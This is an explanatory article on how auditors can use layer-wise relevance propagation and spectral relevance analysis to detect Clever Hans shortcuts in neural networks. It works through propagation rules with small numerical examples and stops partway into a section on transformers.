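# Layer-wise relevance propagation and spectral relevance analysis as tools for auditing neural networks

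## What does an auditor need to know about a neural network's predictions?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) are methods for examining why a neural network produces its outputs. A neural network is a computer model that an algorithm fits to examples. No one writes the rules it uses to sort X-rays or loan applications, so an auditor can't look them up. LRP divides a single output among the parts of the input, such as the pixels of an image. SpRAy groups many of these explanations so that a person can see the different features of the input that lead a model to the same answer.

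Both methods are of interest to auditors, meaning people who examine a model independently of the team that built it or on behalf of someone else. Some auditors work for the state. Germany's federal audit office, the Bundesrechnungshof, wrote the *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* with its counterparts in Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom as a working tool for auditing machine learning in public administration. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as a system's capacity to be independently assessed against ethical, legal and technical standards throughout its life. This capacity is in doubt for neural networks because people cannot sufficiently trace or verify the decisions of deep learning systems, according to a report by the Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin (Fraunhofer HHI, 2021) on a workshop it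 held with Germany's technical inspection association and federal office for information security.

### From input to output score

A network consists of layers. The input layer holds the data as numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel. Every later layer consists of neurons, small units that each compute a single number, the activation, from the activations in the layer before. Each connection between two neurons has a weight, which fixes how strongly one affects the other and in which direction. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, write the step as

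$$a_j = \rho\Big(\sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big)$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in the earlier layer, $w_{ij}$ is the weight on its connection to neuron $j$, $b_j$ is a constant, and $\rho$ is a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a neuron receives activations of 0.8 and 0.5 over connections with weights 2 and −1, and its constant is 0.1. The sum is 1.6 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.2, which the neuron passes on. If the second weight were −4, the sum would be −0.3 and the neuron would pass on zero.

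The last layer produces the output score. For a yes-or-no task, this is one number, $f(x)$, and a value above zero counts as a yes. For a choice among many classes, there is one score per class, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps until the scores fit the labels people gave the examples.

An auditor with access to the model can read every weight and activation and still not know why a score came out high. Bach, Binder and colleagues attribute this difficulty to non-linearity in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. A linear model gives each feature one weight that applies to every case. In a network, the effect of a pixel depends on which neurons the rest of the image activates, so the same pixel can raise the score of one image and do nothing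 in another. Lapuschkin and colleagues illustrate this with iris flowers. Their linear classifier separated the species by sepal width for every flower, while their non-linear classifier used a different mix of sepal width and length from flower to flower. These results can be plotted on paper because there are only two measurements, but a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values, too many to plot this way.

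### What a test score leaves open

Developers usually judge a model by its test score. They split their data at random, train the model on one part and count its correct answers on the other. This catches a model that has only memorised its training examples. But a random split gives both parts the same peculiarities, so a model that relies on them in training can also score well on the test.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-layer network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, it did no better than random guessing, because it had sorted the pictures by location. At least three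 rules fit the original data: shape, location and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). More test pictures from the same source could not have shown which rule the network had learned.

Psychologists met this problem in Berlin in 1904 with a horse called Clever Hans. Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, had taught Hans to answer questions by tapping a forefoot, and Hans appeared to add fractions, read German and know the calendar. Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was away, which seemed to rule out a trick. In September a commission of thirteen men reported that they had found no trickery. Carl Stumpf, the psychologist who had called for the commission, later complained that many people took the report to mean that Hans could think, which the commission had not set out to determine.

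Pfungst (1911), in *Clever Hans*, described the experiments that settled the matter. He alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present knew it. Hans tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, but in only 8% of 49 trials when nobody did. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, and 29 of 31 when each was repeated with the result known. He also needed to see the questioner. In tests with large blinders, he answered 2 of 35 questions correctly when he could not see the questioner and 89% of 56 when he could. Pfungst then found the cue. After asking a question, the questioner leaned forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. At the right count the questioner's head jerked up slightly,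 and Hans stopped. The questioners did not know they were doing this. Pfungst could make the horse fail by suppressing the movements, and could get any number he liked by making them on purpose.

Under ordinary conditions, Hans was right about nine times in ten. More trials under these conditions would only have confirmed that figure, because every questioner who knew the answer also supplied the cue. Investigators learned more by separating the cue from the question.

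The link between a head movement and a correct sum is a spurious correlation, meaning a statistical link between a feature and a label that holds in the data but not in the task itself. Researchers call it a Clever Hans strategy when a model reaches correct answers by relying on such a link. The feature is often an artefact, something that got into the data unintentionally, such as the source tag that one image classifier used to recognise photographs of horses. Other spurious correlations arise naturally. For example, cows mostly stand on grass, and Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognise cows on pasture but miss them on a beach.

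In one medical example, a classifier detected pneumonia well in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token that appeared on the scan. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, identifying the hospital was enough to make reasonably good predictions.

A recent comparison suggests that whole datasets can easily carry such accidents. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise*, took five collections of clinical speech recordings and trained classifiers on the full audio, on the first second only, and on the passages without speech. In TORGO, a collection for detecting the speech disorder dysarthria, classifiers using one set of acoustic measurements scored 0.82 on full recordings and 0.90 on the silences, on a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both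 missed cases and false alarms. In another collection, classifiers given only the silences identified where the recording had been made with a score of 0.89. In one of the two Parkinson's collections, however, silence gave clearly worse results than speech in the unprocessed recordings. The TORGO scores also rest on very few people, since the collection has fifteen speakers and the researchers held out about a fifth of them for testing. The classifiers were ensembles of decision trees rather than neural networks, but the experiment shows that the recordings contain a cue that any kind of model might pick up. To find out whether a particular model trained on full recordings uses that cue, an auditor has to examine the model itself.

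Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that neural networks tend to prefer simple features, such as a watermark or a background colour, over complex ones that are relevant to the task. Because validation and test data often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, accuracy stays high while developers choose and evaluate their model, but can drop sharply once it is in use. It is unclear how many deployed systems have this problem. In the Bernstein Network's press release *How intelligent is Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), Klaus-Robert Müller of TU Berlin, who helped develop both LRP and SpRAy, called it quite conceivable that as many as half of the AI systems then in use relied on Clever Hans strategies. He gave no count, so the remark is probably best treated as an informed guess.

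### One prediction or a whole dataset

If an auditor cannot tell from a model's accuracy what the model bases its decisions on, the auditor has to examine that basis directly, either for a single case or for the model as a whole.

A local explanation concerns one prediction. It may be an attribution, which gives each input feature a score for its share in the prediction. These scores can be drawn over an image as a heatmap. A local explanation may also be a counterfactual, a minimally altered input that would have changed the outcome. A global explanation describes how the model behaves over a dataset. For example, an investigator using concept activation vectors defines a concept such as "striped" with sample images and measures how sensitive the model's output is to it.

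Global and local methods each have a weakness when the auditor does not yet know what to look for. According to Fraunhofer HHI's *Spectral Relevance Analysis*, global methods can only measure effects that the investigator has already thought of, while local methods give detailed explanations but someone must work through thousands or even millions of them. The institute is presenting its own method as the remedy, and its claim about global methods is a little too sweeping. Activation maximisation, which generates an input that drives a chosen neuron or class score as high as possible, requires no concept beforehand, though a person must still interpret the resulting picture. The criticism does hold for concept-based tests, because an investigator who never thinks of metal tokens will not test for them.

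Averaging local explanations does not solve the problem either. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied how a network recognises ships. In some photographs the wheelhouse mattered most, in others the sails or the bow. The average of all the heatmaps highlighted the centre of the image, which is accurate for the dataset as a whole but describes hardly any of the individual decisions. A useful global account has to describe the network's different strategies separately.

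### Three questions for an audit

A patient, a loan applicant or a doctor may want to know why a model made a particular decision, and in some cases the law gives the person affected a right to an explanation. The explanation has to be local, meaning that it accounts for that one prediction. For a chest X-ray, it should show the auditor whether the high score came from the lungs or from the corner with the token. A reasonable explanation for one scan does not show that the model is reliable, since the model may score the next scan for different reasons.

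An auditor needs to know whether the model relies on something it should not. This means examining its behaviour over many cases, often without a particular fault in mind. The auditor also needs a standard, from outside the model, for what it should rely on. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution is in the eye of the beholder. They point out that in medicine people may want a model to improve on human judgement, so an unfamiliar basis for a prediction is not necessarily a bad one. A radiologist can say that a metal token has no bearing on pneumonia. It is harder to judge a faint texture in the lung tissue that no textbook mentions, and a heatmap will not show whether the model should rely on it.

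When developers report that they have removed a spurious correlation by retraining or modifying a model, an auditor needs to know whether the repair worked. The ordinary test score is a poor guide, and may even fall when the repair succeeds. Suppose a test set has 500 scans with pneumonia and 500 without, and a token appears on 480 of the former and 20 of the latter. A model that relies only on the token gets 960 of the 1,000 scans right, or 96%, but fails on all 40 scans that show pneumonia without the token or the token without pneumonia. If a repair makes the model rely on the lungs instead, with 90% accuracy whether or not there is a token, it gets about 36 of those 40 right, but its test score falls by six points.

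To see the improvement, the auditor needs separate results for each combination of class and artefact, so every scan needs a group label that records both. Delzer and Bender observe that such labels are rarely available in practice. They also found that choosing and tuning models on validation data is unreliable when the rare groups have so few samples. In the example, each rare group has 20 scans, so a single scan changes the group's accuracy by five percentage points.

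LRP, which Bach and colleagues published in 2015, helps explain a single decision. Lapuschkin and colleagues added SpRAy in 2019 to search whole datasets for decisions based on grounds the model should not rely on. An auditor can run both again on a repaired model, but will still need test data in which the artefact and the label don't always occur together.

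## How does LRP divide a prediction among the input features?

LRP starts with the output score from an ordinary forward pass and works backwards through the network. It assigns the whole score to the output neuron as its relevance, then divides that relevance among the neurons in the previous layer according to how much each one contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the input features. The formula for dividing the relevance is called the propagation rule. Researchers have proposed several rules, and the choice between them can determine whether a feature appears to count for or against a prediction.

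### The general rule

A linear model is easy to explain because its output is a sum with one term per feature. If $f = 3x_1 - x_2$ and the input is (1, 2), the output is 3 − 2 = 1, so $x_1$ contributed 3 and $x_2$ contributed −2. Samek, Arras and colleagues start from this case in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* because these contributions have three useful properties. They add up to the output, they depend on both the feature's value and how the model uses it, and their signs show whether a feature supports the output or counts against it.

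The scores need to do more than add up to the output. We could also divide the output of 1 according to the absolute size of the two terms, which gives $x_1$ a score of 0.6 and $x_2$ a score of 0.4. These scores also sum to 1, but $x_2$ now appears to support an output that it lowers. Bach and colleagues use a similar counterexample to show that many decompositions have the right total and that some of them are misleading.

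LRP applies the linear split to every neuron in turn. Let $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ be the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ in the next layer. Neuron $j$ has relevance $R_j$ and passes part of it to each neuron $i$, in proportion to that neuron's share of the sum. Neuron $i$ then adds up what it receives:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

The index $i'$ runs over all the neurons that feed into $j$. Their shares sum to one, so neuron $j$ passes on exactly the relevance it has. Adding up the whole layer gives

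$$\sum_i R_i = \sum_j R_j\,\frac{\sum_i z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} = \sum_j R_j$$

LRP keeps the total relevance the same in every layer, a property called conservation, so the scores of the input features sum to the output $f(x)$. Bach and colleagues defined LRP by this kind of constraint rather than by a single formula, so later researchers could add rules.

In a classifier with many classes, the analyst can choose to explain the predicted class or any other. As *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes, LRP starts from that class's score before the softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities. The other classes start with zero relevance.

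### A network with two inputs

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and no constants:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1 - x_2), \qquad f = h_1 + 2h_2$$

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers with zero. For the input $x = (1, 2)$, the hidden activations are $h_1 = 4$ and $h_2 = 1$, and the output is 4 + 2 = 6.

The output neuron starts with a relevance of 6. Neuron $h_1$ contributed 4 of this and $h_2$ contributed 2, so each receives the amount it contributed as its relevance.

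Next, LRP divides each hidden neuron's relevance between the inputs. The activation of $h_1$ consists of 2 from $x_1$ and 2 from $x_2$, so its relevance of 4 splits into 2 and 2. The activation of $h_2$ is 1, consisting of 3 from $x_1$ and −2 from $x_2$. The shares are 3/1 and −2/1, so its relevance of 2 splits into 6 and −4. $x_1$ therefore receives 2 + 6 = 8 and $x_2$ receives 2 − 4 = −2. These scores sum to 6, as conservation requires.

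The example uses the general rule unmodified, which researchers call LRP-0. The scores can be larger than the output because opposing contributions partly cancel. Here $h_2$ received 2 units of relevance and passed 6 to one input and −4 to the other.

### Relevance and the gradient

The gradient is the list of slopes that describe how fast the output changes when each input changes slightly. While both hidden neurons in the example are active, the network simplifies to

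$$f = (2x_1 + x_2) + 2(3x_1 - x_2) = 8x_1 - x_2$$

so its gradient is (8, −1). Sensitivity analysis, an older explanation method, scores each feature by the size of its slope. It may use absolute values, here (8, 1), or squares, here (64, 1).

*Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference between sensitivity and relevance with a photograph of a scooter. Sensitivity analysis, which shows what would change the score, highlighted parts of the empty street, because adding something like a motorbike there would raise the scooter score. LRP, which divides the present score among the input features, highlighted the scooter itself. In a linear model, a feature's relevance is its slope multiplied by its value, so a feature with a value of zero gets no relevance however steep its slope.

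The same multiplication works for LRP-0 in the example. Multiplying the gradient (8, −1) by the input (1, 2) gives (8, −2), exactly the LRP-0 scores. To see why, suppose that every neuron $j$ in some layer has relevance $R_j = a_j g_j$, where $g_j$ is the slope of the output with respect to $a_j$. The output neuron satisfies this, because its slope with respect to itself is 1. An active ReLU neuron passes on its sum unchanged, so its activation $a_j$ equals the denominator in the rule, and the two cancel:

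$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{a_j}\, a_j g_j = a_i \sum_j w_{ij}\, g_j$$

By the chain rule, the sum over the active neurons is the slope of the output with respect to $a_i$. The relation therefore also holds one layer further down and, by repeating the argument, at the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists this equivalence for ReLU networks without constants among the known overlaps between explanation methods. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) proves it for networks that also have constants, provided the constants receive their own share of relevance.

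The equivalence does not hold for every network. Gibaru and Nyiri tested ConvNeXt-Tiny, an image classifier with a smoother activation function and normalisation layers that rescale activations. The rank correlation between LRP-0 and gradient times input was 0.12, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

In ReLU networks, LRP-0 shares the gradient's main weakness. A tiny change in the input can switch a neuron on or off and change the slopes abruptly. In the example, $h_2$ switches off when $x_2$ reaches 3. At $x = (1,\ 2.99)$ the output is 5.01 and the LRP-0 scores are (8, −2.99). At $x = (1,\ 3.01)$ the output is again 5.01, but the scores are (2, 3.01), so the score for $x_2$ has changed from negative to positive.

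Large networks have millions of such switches. Gibaru and Nyiri added noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to 40 photographs and explained the predictions of VGG-16, a widely used 16-layer image classifier. The noise changed the LRP-0 heatmaps by 1.5%, compared with 0.06% to 0.11% for three other rules. All of these changes were small because the noise was tiny, but the change for LRP-0 was at least 13 times as large as for the other rules.

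### Rules that stabilise the scores

The epsilon rule adds a small number $\varepsilon$ to the denominator:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}\big)}\, R_j$$

This prevents division by a number close to zero. The sign factor ensures that the addition moves the denominator away from zero, even when the sum is negative. The rule weakens the relevance that passes through neurons whose inputs nearly cancel. With $\varepsilon = 1$ in the lower layer, much larger than usual, $x_1$ receives only 0.06 through $h_2$ at the unstable point (1, 2.99), where LRP-0 gives it 6. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) used an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001.

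The gamma rule gives positive weights extra influence:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i\,(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'}(w_{i'j} + \gamma w_{i'j}^+)}\, R_j$$

Here $w_{ij}^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. Setting $\gamma = 1$ in the lower layer doubles the positive weights. The contributions to $h_2$ become 6 and −2, which sum to 4, so its relevance of 2 splits into 3 and −1. Both contributions to $h_1$ double, so its relevance still splits into 2 and 2. The total relevances of the inputs are (5, 1).

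So $x_2$, which counted against the output under LRP-0, now supports it. In this example, the score of $x_2$ is $2 - 4/(1 + 3\gamma)$, which is negative when $\gamma$ is below one third, zero at one third and positive above it. For the same input and network, the sign depends entirely on the analyst's choice of $\gamma$.

This form of the gamma rule assumes that inputs and activations are not negative. A negative activation multiplied by a negative weight makes a positive contribution, but the formula does not boost it. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) gives a longer version that treats both signs symmetrically and notes that analysts typically set $\gamma$ above zero to make explanations more robust.

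The alpha-beta rule handles positive and negative contributions separately:

$$R_i = \sum_j \left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+} - \beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^-}\right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

The plus and minus signs mark the positive and negative parts of each contribution. The analyst chooses how much weight to give the negative parts. Some papers absorb the minus sign into $\beta$ and write the condition as $\alpha + \beta = 1$, so an auditor comparing settings needs to know which convention each paper uses.

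With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, only positive contributions count. In the example, $h_2$ sends its whole relevance of 2 to $x_1$, because $x_2$ contributed negatively. $h_1$ again sends 2 to each input, so the totals are (4, 2). This rule is also the limit of the gamma rule as $\gamma$ grows, provided the activations are not negative. In such a network, the scores for a positive output cannot be negative, so they cannot show evidence against that output.

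A common alternative is $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, which allows negative scores. Samek, Montavon and colleagues recommended it in 2016, partly because it produced sharp, attractive heatmaps. Sharp heatmaps may help a reader, but they don't necessarily reflect faithfully how the network made its prediction.

### Relevance that never reaches the input

The epsilon rule does not conserve relevance exactly. A neuron whose contributions sum to $z$ loses the fraction $\varepsilon/(|z| + \varepsilon)$ of its relevance. With $\varepsilon = 1$ in the lower layer of the example, $h_1$ loses a fifth of its relevance and $h_2$ loses half. The input scores become (4.6, −0.4) and sum to 4.2, so the rule has absorbed 1.8 of the output. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) describes this absorption as intended, since the absorbed relevance comes from weak or contradictory contributions.

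Constants (biases) can receive relevance too. Suppose $h_1$ were $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 1)$. For the same input, its activation would still be 4, with 2 from $x_1$, 1 from $x_2$ and 1 from the bias. If the denominator includes the bias, one unit of relevance stays with the bias, and the LRP-0 scores of the inputs are (8, −3), which sum to 5. If the denominator leaves the bias out, the inputs share all 4 units and the total is 6 again, but the inputs also get credit for a part of the score that would be there without them.

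The formulas in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) include the bias in the sum, while those in *EVO-LRP* (2025) do not show one. The choice can matter a great deal in large networks. Gibaru and Nyiri treated each bias in VGG-16 as an extra input and explained the network's predictions for 200 photographs. LRP-0 assigned an average of 92% of the output to the biases, and the positive-only rule assigned 16%. Conservation held almost exactly under both rules, but under LRP-0 the pixels accounted for a net 8% of the score.

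The alpha-beta rule can also break conservation when a neuron doesn't receive both positive and negative contributions. In the example, $h_1$ receives only positive ones. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the formula doubles the positive part and has no negative part to subtract, so $h_1$ passes on twice the relevance it has. The output neuron does the same. The final scores are (16, 4), which sum to 20 instead of 6.

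Gibaru and Nyiri correct this by using ordinary proportional shares wherever positive or negative contributions are missing. The corrected scores in the example are (6, 0), which again sum to 6. In ConvNeXt-Tiny, where some neurons receive only negative contributions, they found that the uncorrected positive-only rule lost 45% of the output on the median photograph. These results qualify the claim in their earlier paper, *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, that the alpha-beta rule guarantees conservation whenever its two parameters satisfy the condition.

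### Rules for the input layer

Hidden ReLU neurons have activations of zero or more, and a neuron at zero is inactive. But a black input pixel may have the value zero and still be informative, for example as part of a dark letter on a white page. All the rules so far multiply by the input value, so they would give this pixel no relevance. Many programs also shift pixel values so that some are negative. CLEVR-XAI's experiments therefore included three special rules for the first layer: the box rule, the $w^2$ rule and the flat rule.

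The box rule is for features with a known range, such as pixels. If $l_i$ and $u_i$ are the lowest and highest values that feature $i$ can take, the rule replaces $z_{ij}$ with

$$x_i w_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^+ - u_i w_{ij}^-$$

where $w_{ij}^-$ is the weight if it is negative and zero otherwise. This measures how far the feature is from the value that would lower the neuron's sum the most. A black pixel can now receive relevance if a lighter one would have lowered the sum. If both inputs in the example range from 0 to 3, the scores are (3.5, 2.5).

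The $w^2$ rule suits features that can take any real value. It divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights, regardless of the input values, and gives (5, 1) in the example.

The flat rule ignores the weights as well and gives every input of a neuron the same share. In the example it gives (3, 3), which is useless for a network with only two inputs. In an image network, however, a neuron in the first layer usually sees only a small patch, such as three by three pixels. Spreading its relevance evenly over the patch smooths the heatmap while still showing which part of the image mattered. The flat rule is therefore reasonable for locating evidence, but it doesn't show which pixels within a patch mattered.

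### Why analysts combine rules

Samek, Montavon and colleagues concluded in 2016 that no single rule works equally well for all models and datasets. Analysts therefore usually choose a composite, which assigns different rules to different layers. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Montavon, Binder and colleagues, 2019) treats the choice of rule at each layer as part of getting a good explanation.

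A common composite for image classifiers uses LRP-0 or the epsilon rule near the output, the gamma or positive-only rule in the middle and lower layers, and the box or flat rule at the input. The layers near the output contain the information that separates the classes, which is a reason to keep negative contributions there. In the lower layers, many small contributions cancel one another, and favouring the positive ones removes much of the noise.

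Using the same stabilising rule in every layer can hide differences between classes. Gibaru and Nyiri compared VGG-16 heatmaps for the two highest-scoring classes of each of 50 photographs. The positive-only rule, applied in every layer, ranked the pixels almost identically for both classes. An auditor would have learned very little from these heatmaps about why the model preferred one class to the other.

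CLEVR-XAI describes preparing a network for LRP by merging batch normalisation, which rescales activations, with the neighbouring layer. LRP can then treat both as one weighted sum. A max-pooling neuron passes on only its largest input, so that input receives all of the neuron's relevance.

The drawback of composites is that someone has to choose the rules and their parameters. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* calls this the main problem with the modified rules, because good settings depend on the dataset. *EVO-LRP* uses an evolutionary search to find settings automatically, but the search has to optimize some measure of quality, and settings that score well on that measure may not give the most faithful explanation. Sarpong and Commey argue that researchers should always report the assumptions behind an attribution with it. For LRP this means at least the composite, the parameter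 values and the treatment of biases. Without them, an auditor cannot reproduce a heatmap or tell whether a negative score would stay negative under a different rule.

### Removing one input at a time

Removing a feature and seeing how the output changes seems a natural way to check the scores. In the example, setting $x_1$ to zero gives $h_1 = 2$ and $h_2 = 0$, so the output falls by 4, from 6 to 2. Setting $x_2$ to zero gives $h_1 = 2$ and $h_2 = 3$, so the output rises by 2, from 6 to 8.

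| Rule in the lower layer | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LRP-0 | 8 | −2 | 6 |
| Epsilon, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 4.6 | −0.4 | 4.2 |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Positive-only ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$) | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Alpha-beta ($\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$), corrected | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Flat | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| **Fall in output when the feature alone is zero** | **4** | **−2** | **2** |

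LRP-0 gives $x_2$ a score equal to the effect of removing it, but gives $x_1$ twice the effect of removing it. The positive-only rule matches the effect of removing $x_1$ but gives $x_2$ a positive score, even though removing $x_2$ raises the output. None of the rules in the table matches both effects, and no rule that conserves relevance can, because the effects sum to 2 and the scores must sum to 6.

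The effects do not add up because the inputs interact. LRP-0 gives $x_1$ a score of 8 because the output's slope with respect to $x_1$ is 8 at the actual input, where $x_1 = 1$. But as $x_1$ falls to 0, $h_2$ switches off at $x_1 = 2/3$ and the slope drops to 2. The output therefore falls by $8 \times 1/3 + 2 \times 2/3 = 4$ in total.

The order of removal matters for the same reason. If we remove $x_1$ first, the output falls by 4, and removing $x_2$ then lowers it by another 2, which matches the positive-only scores. If we remove $x_2$ first, the output rises by 2, and removing $x_1$ then lowers it by 8, which matches the LRP-0 scores. Both sets of scores therefore describe a real sequence of changes, but this match comes from the small size of the network, and we should not expect it in larger ones.

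An auditor therefore can't assume that a relevance score equals the amount by which the output would fall without the feature. The effect of removing a feature also depends on what value replaces it, and zero may not be a sensible choice. Researchers test faithfulness on real networks by altering many features in order of relevance, which is less strict than requiring each score to match the effect of removing its feature.

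### Deep Taylor decomposition

Montavon, Lapuschkin and colleagues gave a mathematical justification for some of LRP's rules in 2017 and called it deep Taylor decomposition.

A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a reference point $\tilde{x}$ using its slopes there. If the function is zero at the reference point, its value at $x$ is roughly a sum with one term per feature:

$$f(x) \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\tilde{x})\,(x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$$

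Each term can serve as a relevance score. It combines a slope with the distance between the feature's actual value and its reference value.

Applying this once to a whole deep network works badly. Samek, Arras and colleagues explain that a network has many possible reference points, but few resemble real data, and the slopes of deep networks are very noisy. Features may also matter only in combination. For example, the slopes of $f(x, y) = xy$ are both zero at the origin, so they give no information about how the product arises.

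Deep Taylor decomposition avoids these difficulties by expanding one neuron at a time. It assumes that the relevance of neuron $j$ is its activation times a positive constant, $R_j = a_j c_j$. To find the reference point, it reduces the inputs that contribute positively to the neuron, in equal proportion, until the neuron's activation is almost zero, and leaves the other inputs unchanged.

In the example, $h_2$ has an activation of 1 and a relevance of 2, so $c_2 = 2$ and $R_2 = 2(3x_1 - x_2)$ while the neuron is active. Only $x_1$ contributes positively. Reducing it from 1 to 2/3 brings the activation to zero, so the reference point is (2/3, 2). The slopes of $R_2$ are 6 and −2, and the inputs differ from the reference point by 1/3 and 0, so the terms are 6 × 1/3 = 2 for $x_1$ and −2 × 0 = 0 for $x_2$. Both inputs contribute positively to $h_1$, so its reference point is the origin, and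 its terms are 2 and 2. The totals are (4, 2), the same as under the positive-only rule. Using the origin as the reference point for both neurons would give the LRP-0 scores, (8, −2).

The derivation shows which reference point each set of scores assumes. The positive-only rule measures $h_2$ relative to its value at a nearby input that just fails to activate it, while LRP-0 measures it relative to its value at an all-zero input. The mathematics does not determine which reference point an auditor should use, so someone still has to choose.

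The derivation has two further limits. In a network with several hidden layers, the factor $c_j$ is only approximately constant. Samek, Montavon and colleagues argue that it varies little because it results from two nested sums, which is plausible for large layers but not guaranteed. The derivation also covers the alpha-beta rule only when $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, as *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks* (2021) notes, so it does not justify the popular setting of $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$.

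### A derivation from optimal transport

Gibaru and Nyiri offer a more general derivation based on optimal transport, a branch of mathematics about moving a quantity from one place to another in the best way under given constraints. In their version, the quantity is relevance, and it flows backwards along the network's connections. They treat conservation as a constraint on this flow, so the relevance arriving at each hidden neuron must equal the relevance leaving it, much like electric current at a junction.

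Many flows satisfy this constraint. To select one, the analyst chooses a reference, a set of numbers from the forward pass that shows how each neuron's inputs contributed. The method then finds the flow whose proportions at each neuron are closest to those of the reference, as measured by relative entropy, which is zero when two sets of proportions are identical and positive otherwise. The flow's signs must also match the pattern of signs in the reference.

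For $h_2$, if the reference is the signed contributions, 3 and −2, the two flows must be in the ratio 3 to −2 and sum to the neuron's relevance of 2. They are therefore 6 and −4, the same as under LRP-0. If the reference contains only the positive contributions, 3 and 0, the flows are 2 and 0, as under the positive-only rule. Using a weighted mixture of positive and negative contributions as the reference gives the alpha-beta rule.

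Gibaru and Nyiri prove that the best flow is unique and that its relative entropy is always zero, so it reproduces the reference's proportions exactly. The result puts several rules into one framework and shows precisely where the alpha-beta rule stops conserving relevance. However, it does little to settle which rule is right, because choosing a reference means choosing a rule. Gibaru and Nyiri acknowledge that the theorem neither determines which reference to use nor guarantees a faithful explanation.

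The framework also leads to a new method, Sinkhorn relevance propagation, which compares the amounts on each connection instead of the proportions at each neuron. A drawback is that its scores can change if we multiply a hidden neuron's activation by nine and divide its outgoing weights by nine, even though the network's outputs stay the same. The positive-only rule gives the same scores for both versions of the network.

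### Cost

LRP needs one forward pass to compute and store the activations and one backward pass to distribute the relevance. The backward pass takes roughly as long as computing a gradient. Explaining another class requires another backward pass. Testing the input values of a colour photograph one at a time would instead take about 150,000 forward passes.

On VGG-16 with a modest graphics card, Gibaru and Nyiri measured median times per image of 0.11 seconds for LRP-0, 0.16 for the positive-only rule and 0.26 for the corrected alpha-beta rule. At 0.16 seconds per image, 10,000 explanations take about 27 minutes, so an auditor can easily explain a whole test set. Sinkhorn relevance propagation in its basic form took 22 seconds per image, so 10,000 explanations would take about two and a half days.

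LRP is fast because it uses the network's weights and activations directly, so an auditor who can only submit inputs and read outputs cannot run it. The analyst also needs a suitable rule for every type of layer. Attention layers, for example, multiply activations by one another and need their own rules.

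## How is LRP applied to transformers and language models?

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers called an embedding. To continue a text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. LRP can start from one of these scores and work back to the input tokens. The ordinary propagation rules cover most of the layers but fail at attention and normalisation.

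An early adaptation, *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), used LRP to measure how much individual attention units contributed to an output. It avoided part of the problem by not scoring the input tokens.

### Where the original rules fail

Attention combines information from different positions in a text. The network computes three lists of numbers for each token, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the query at position $j$ with the key at every position $i$, which gives a matching score $z_{ij}$. A softmax turns these scores into positive weights $p_{ij}$ that sum to one, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

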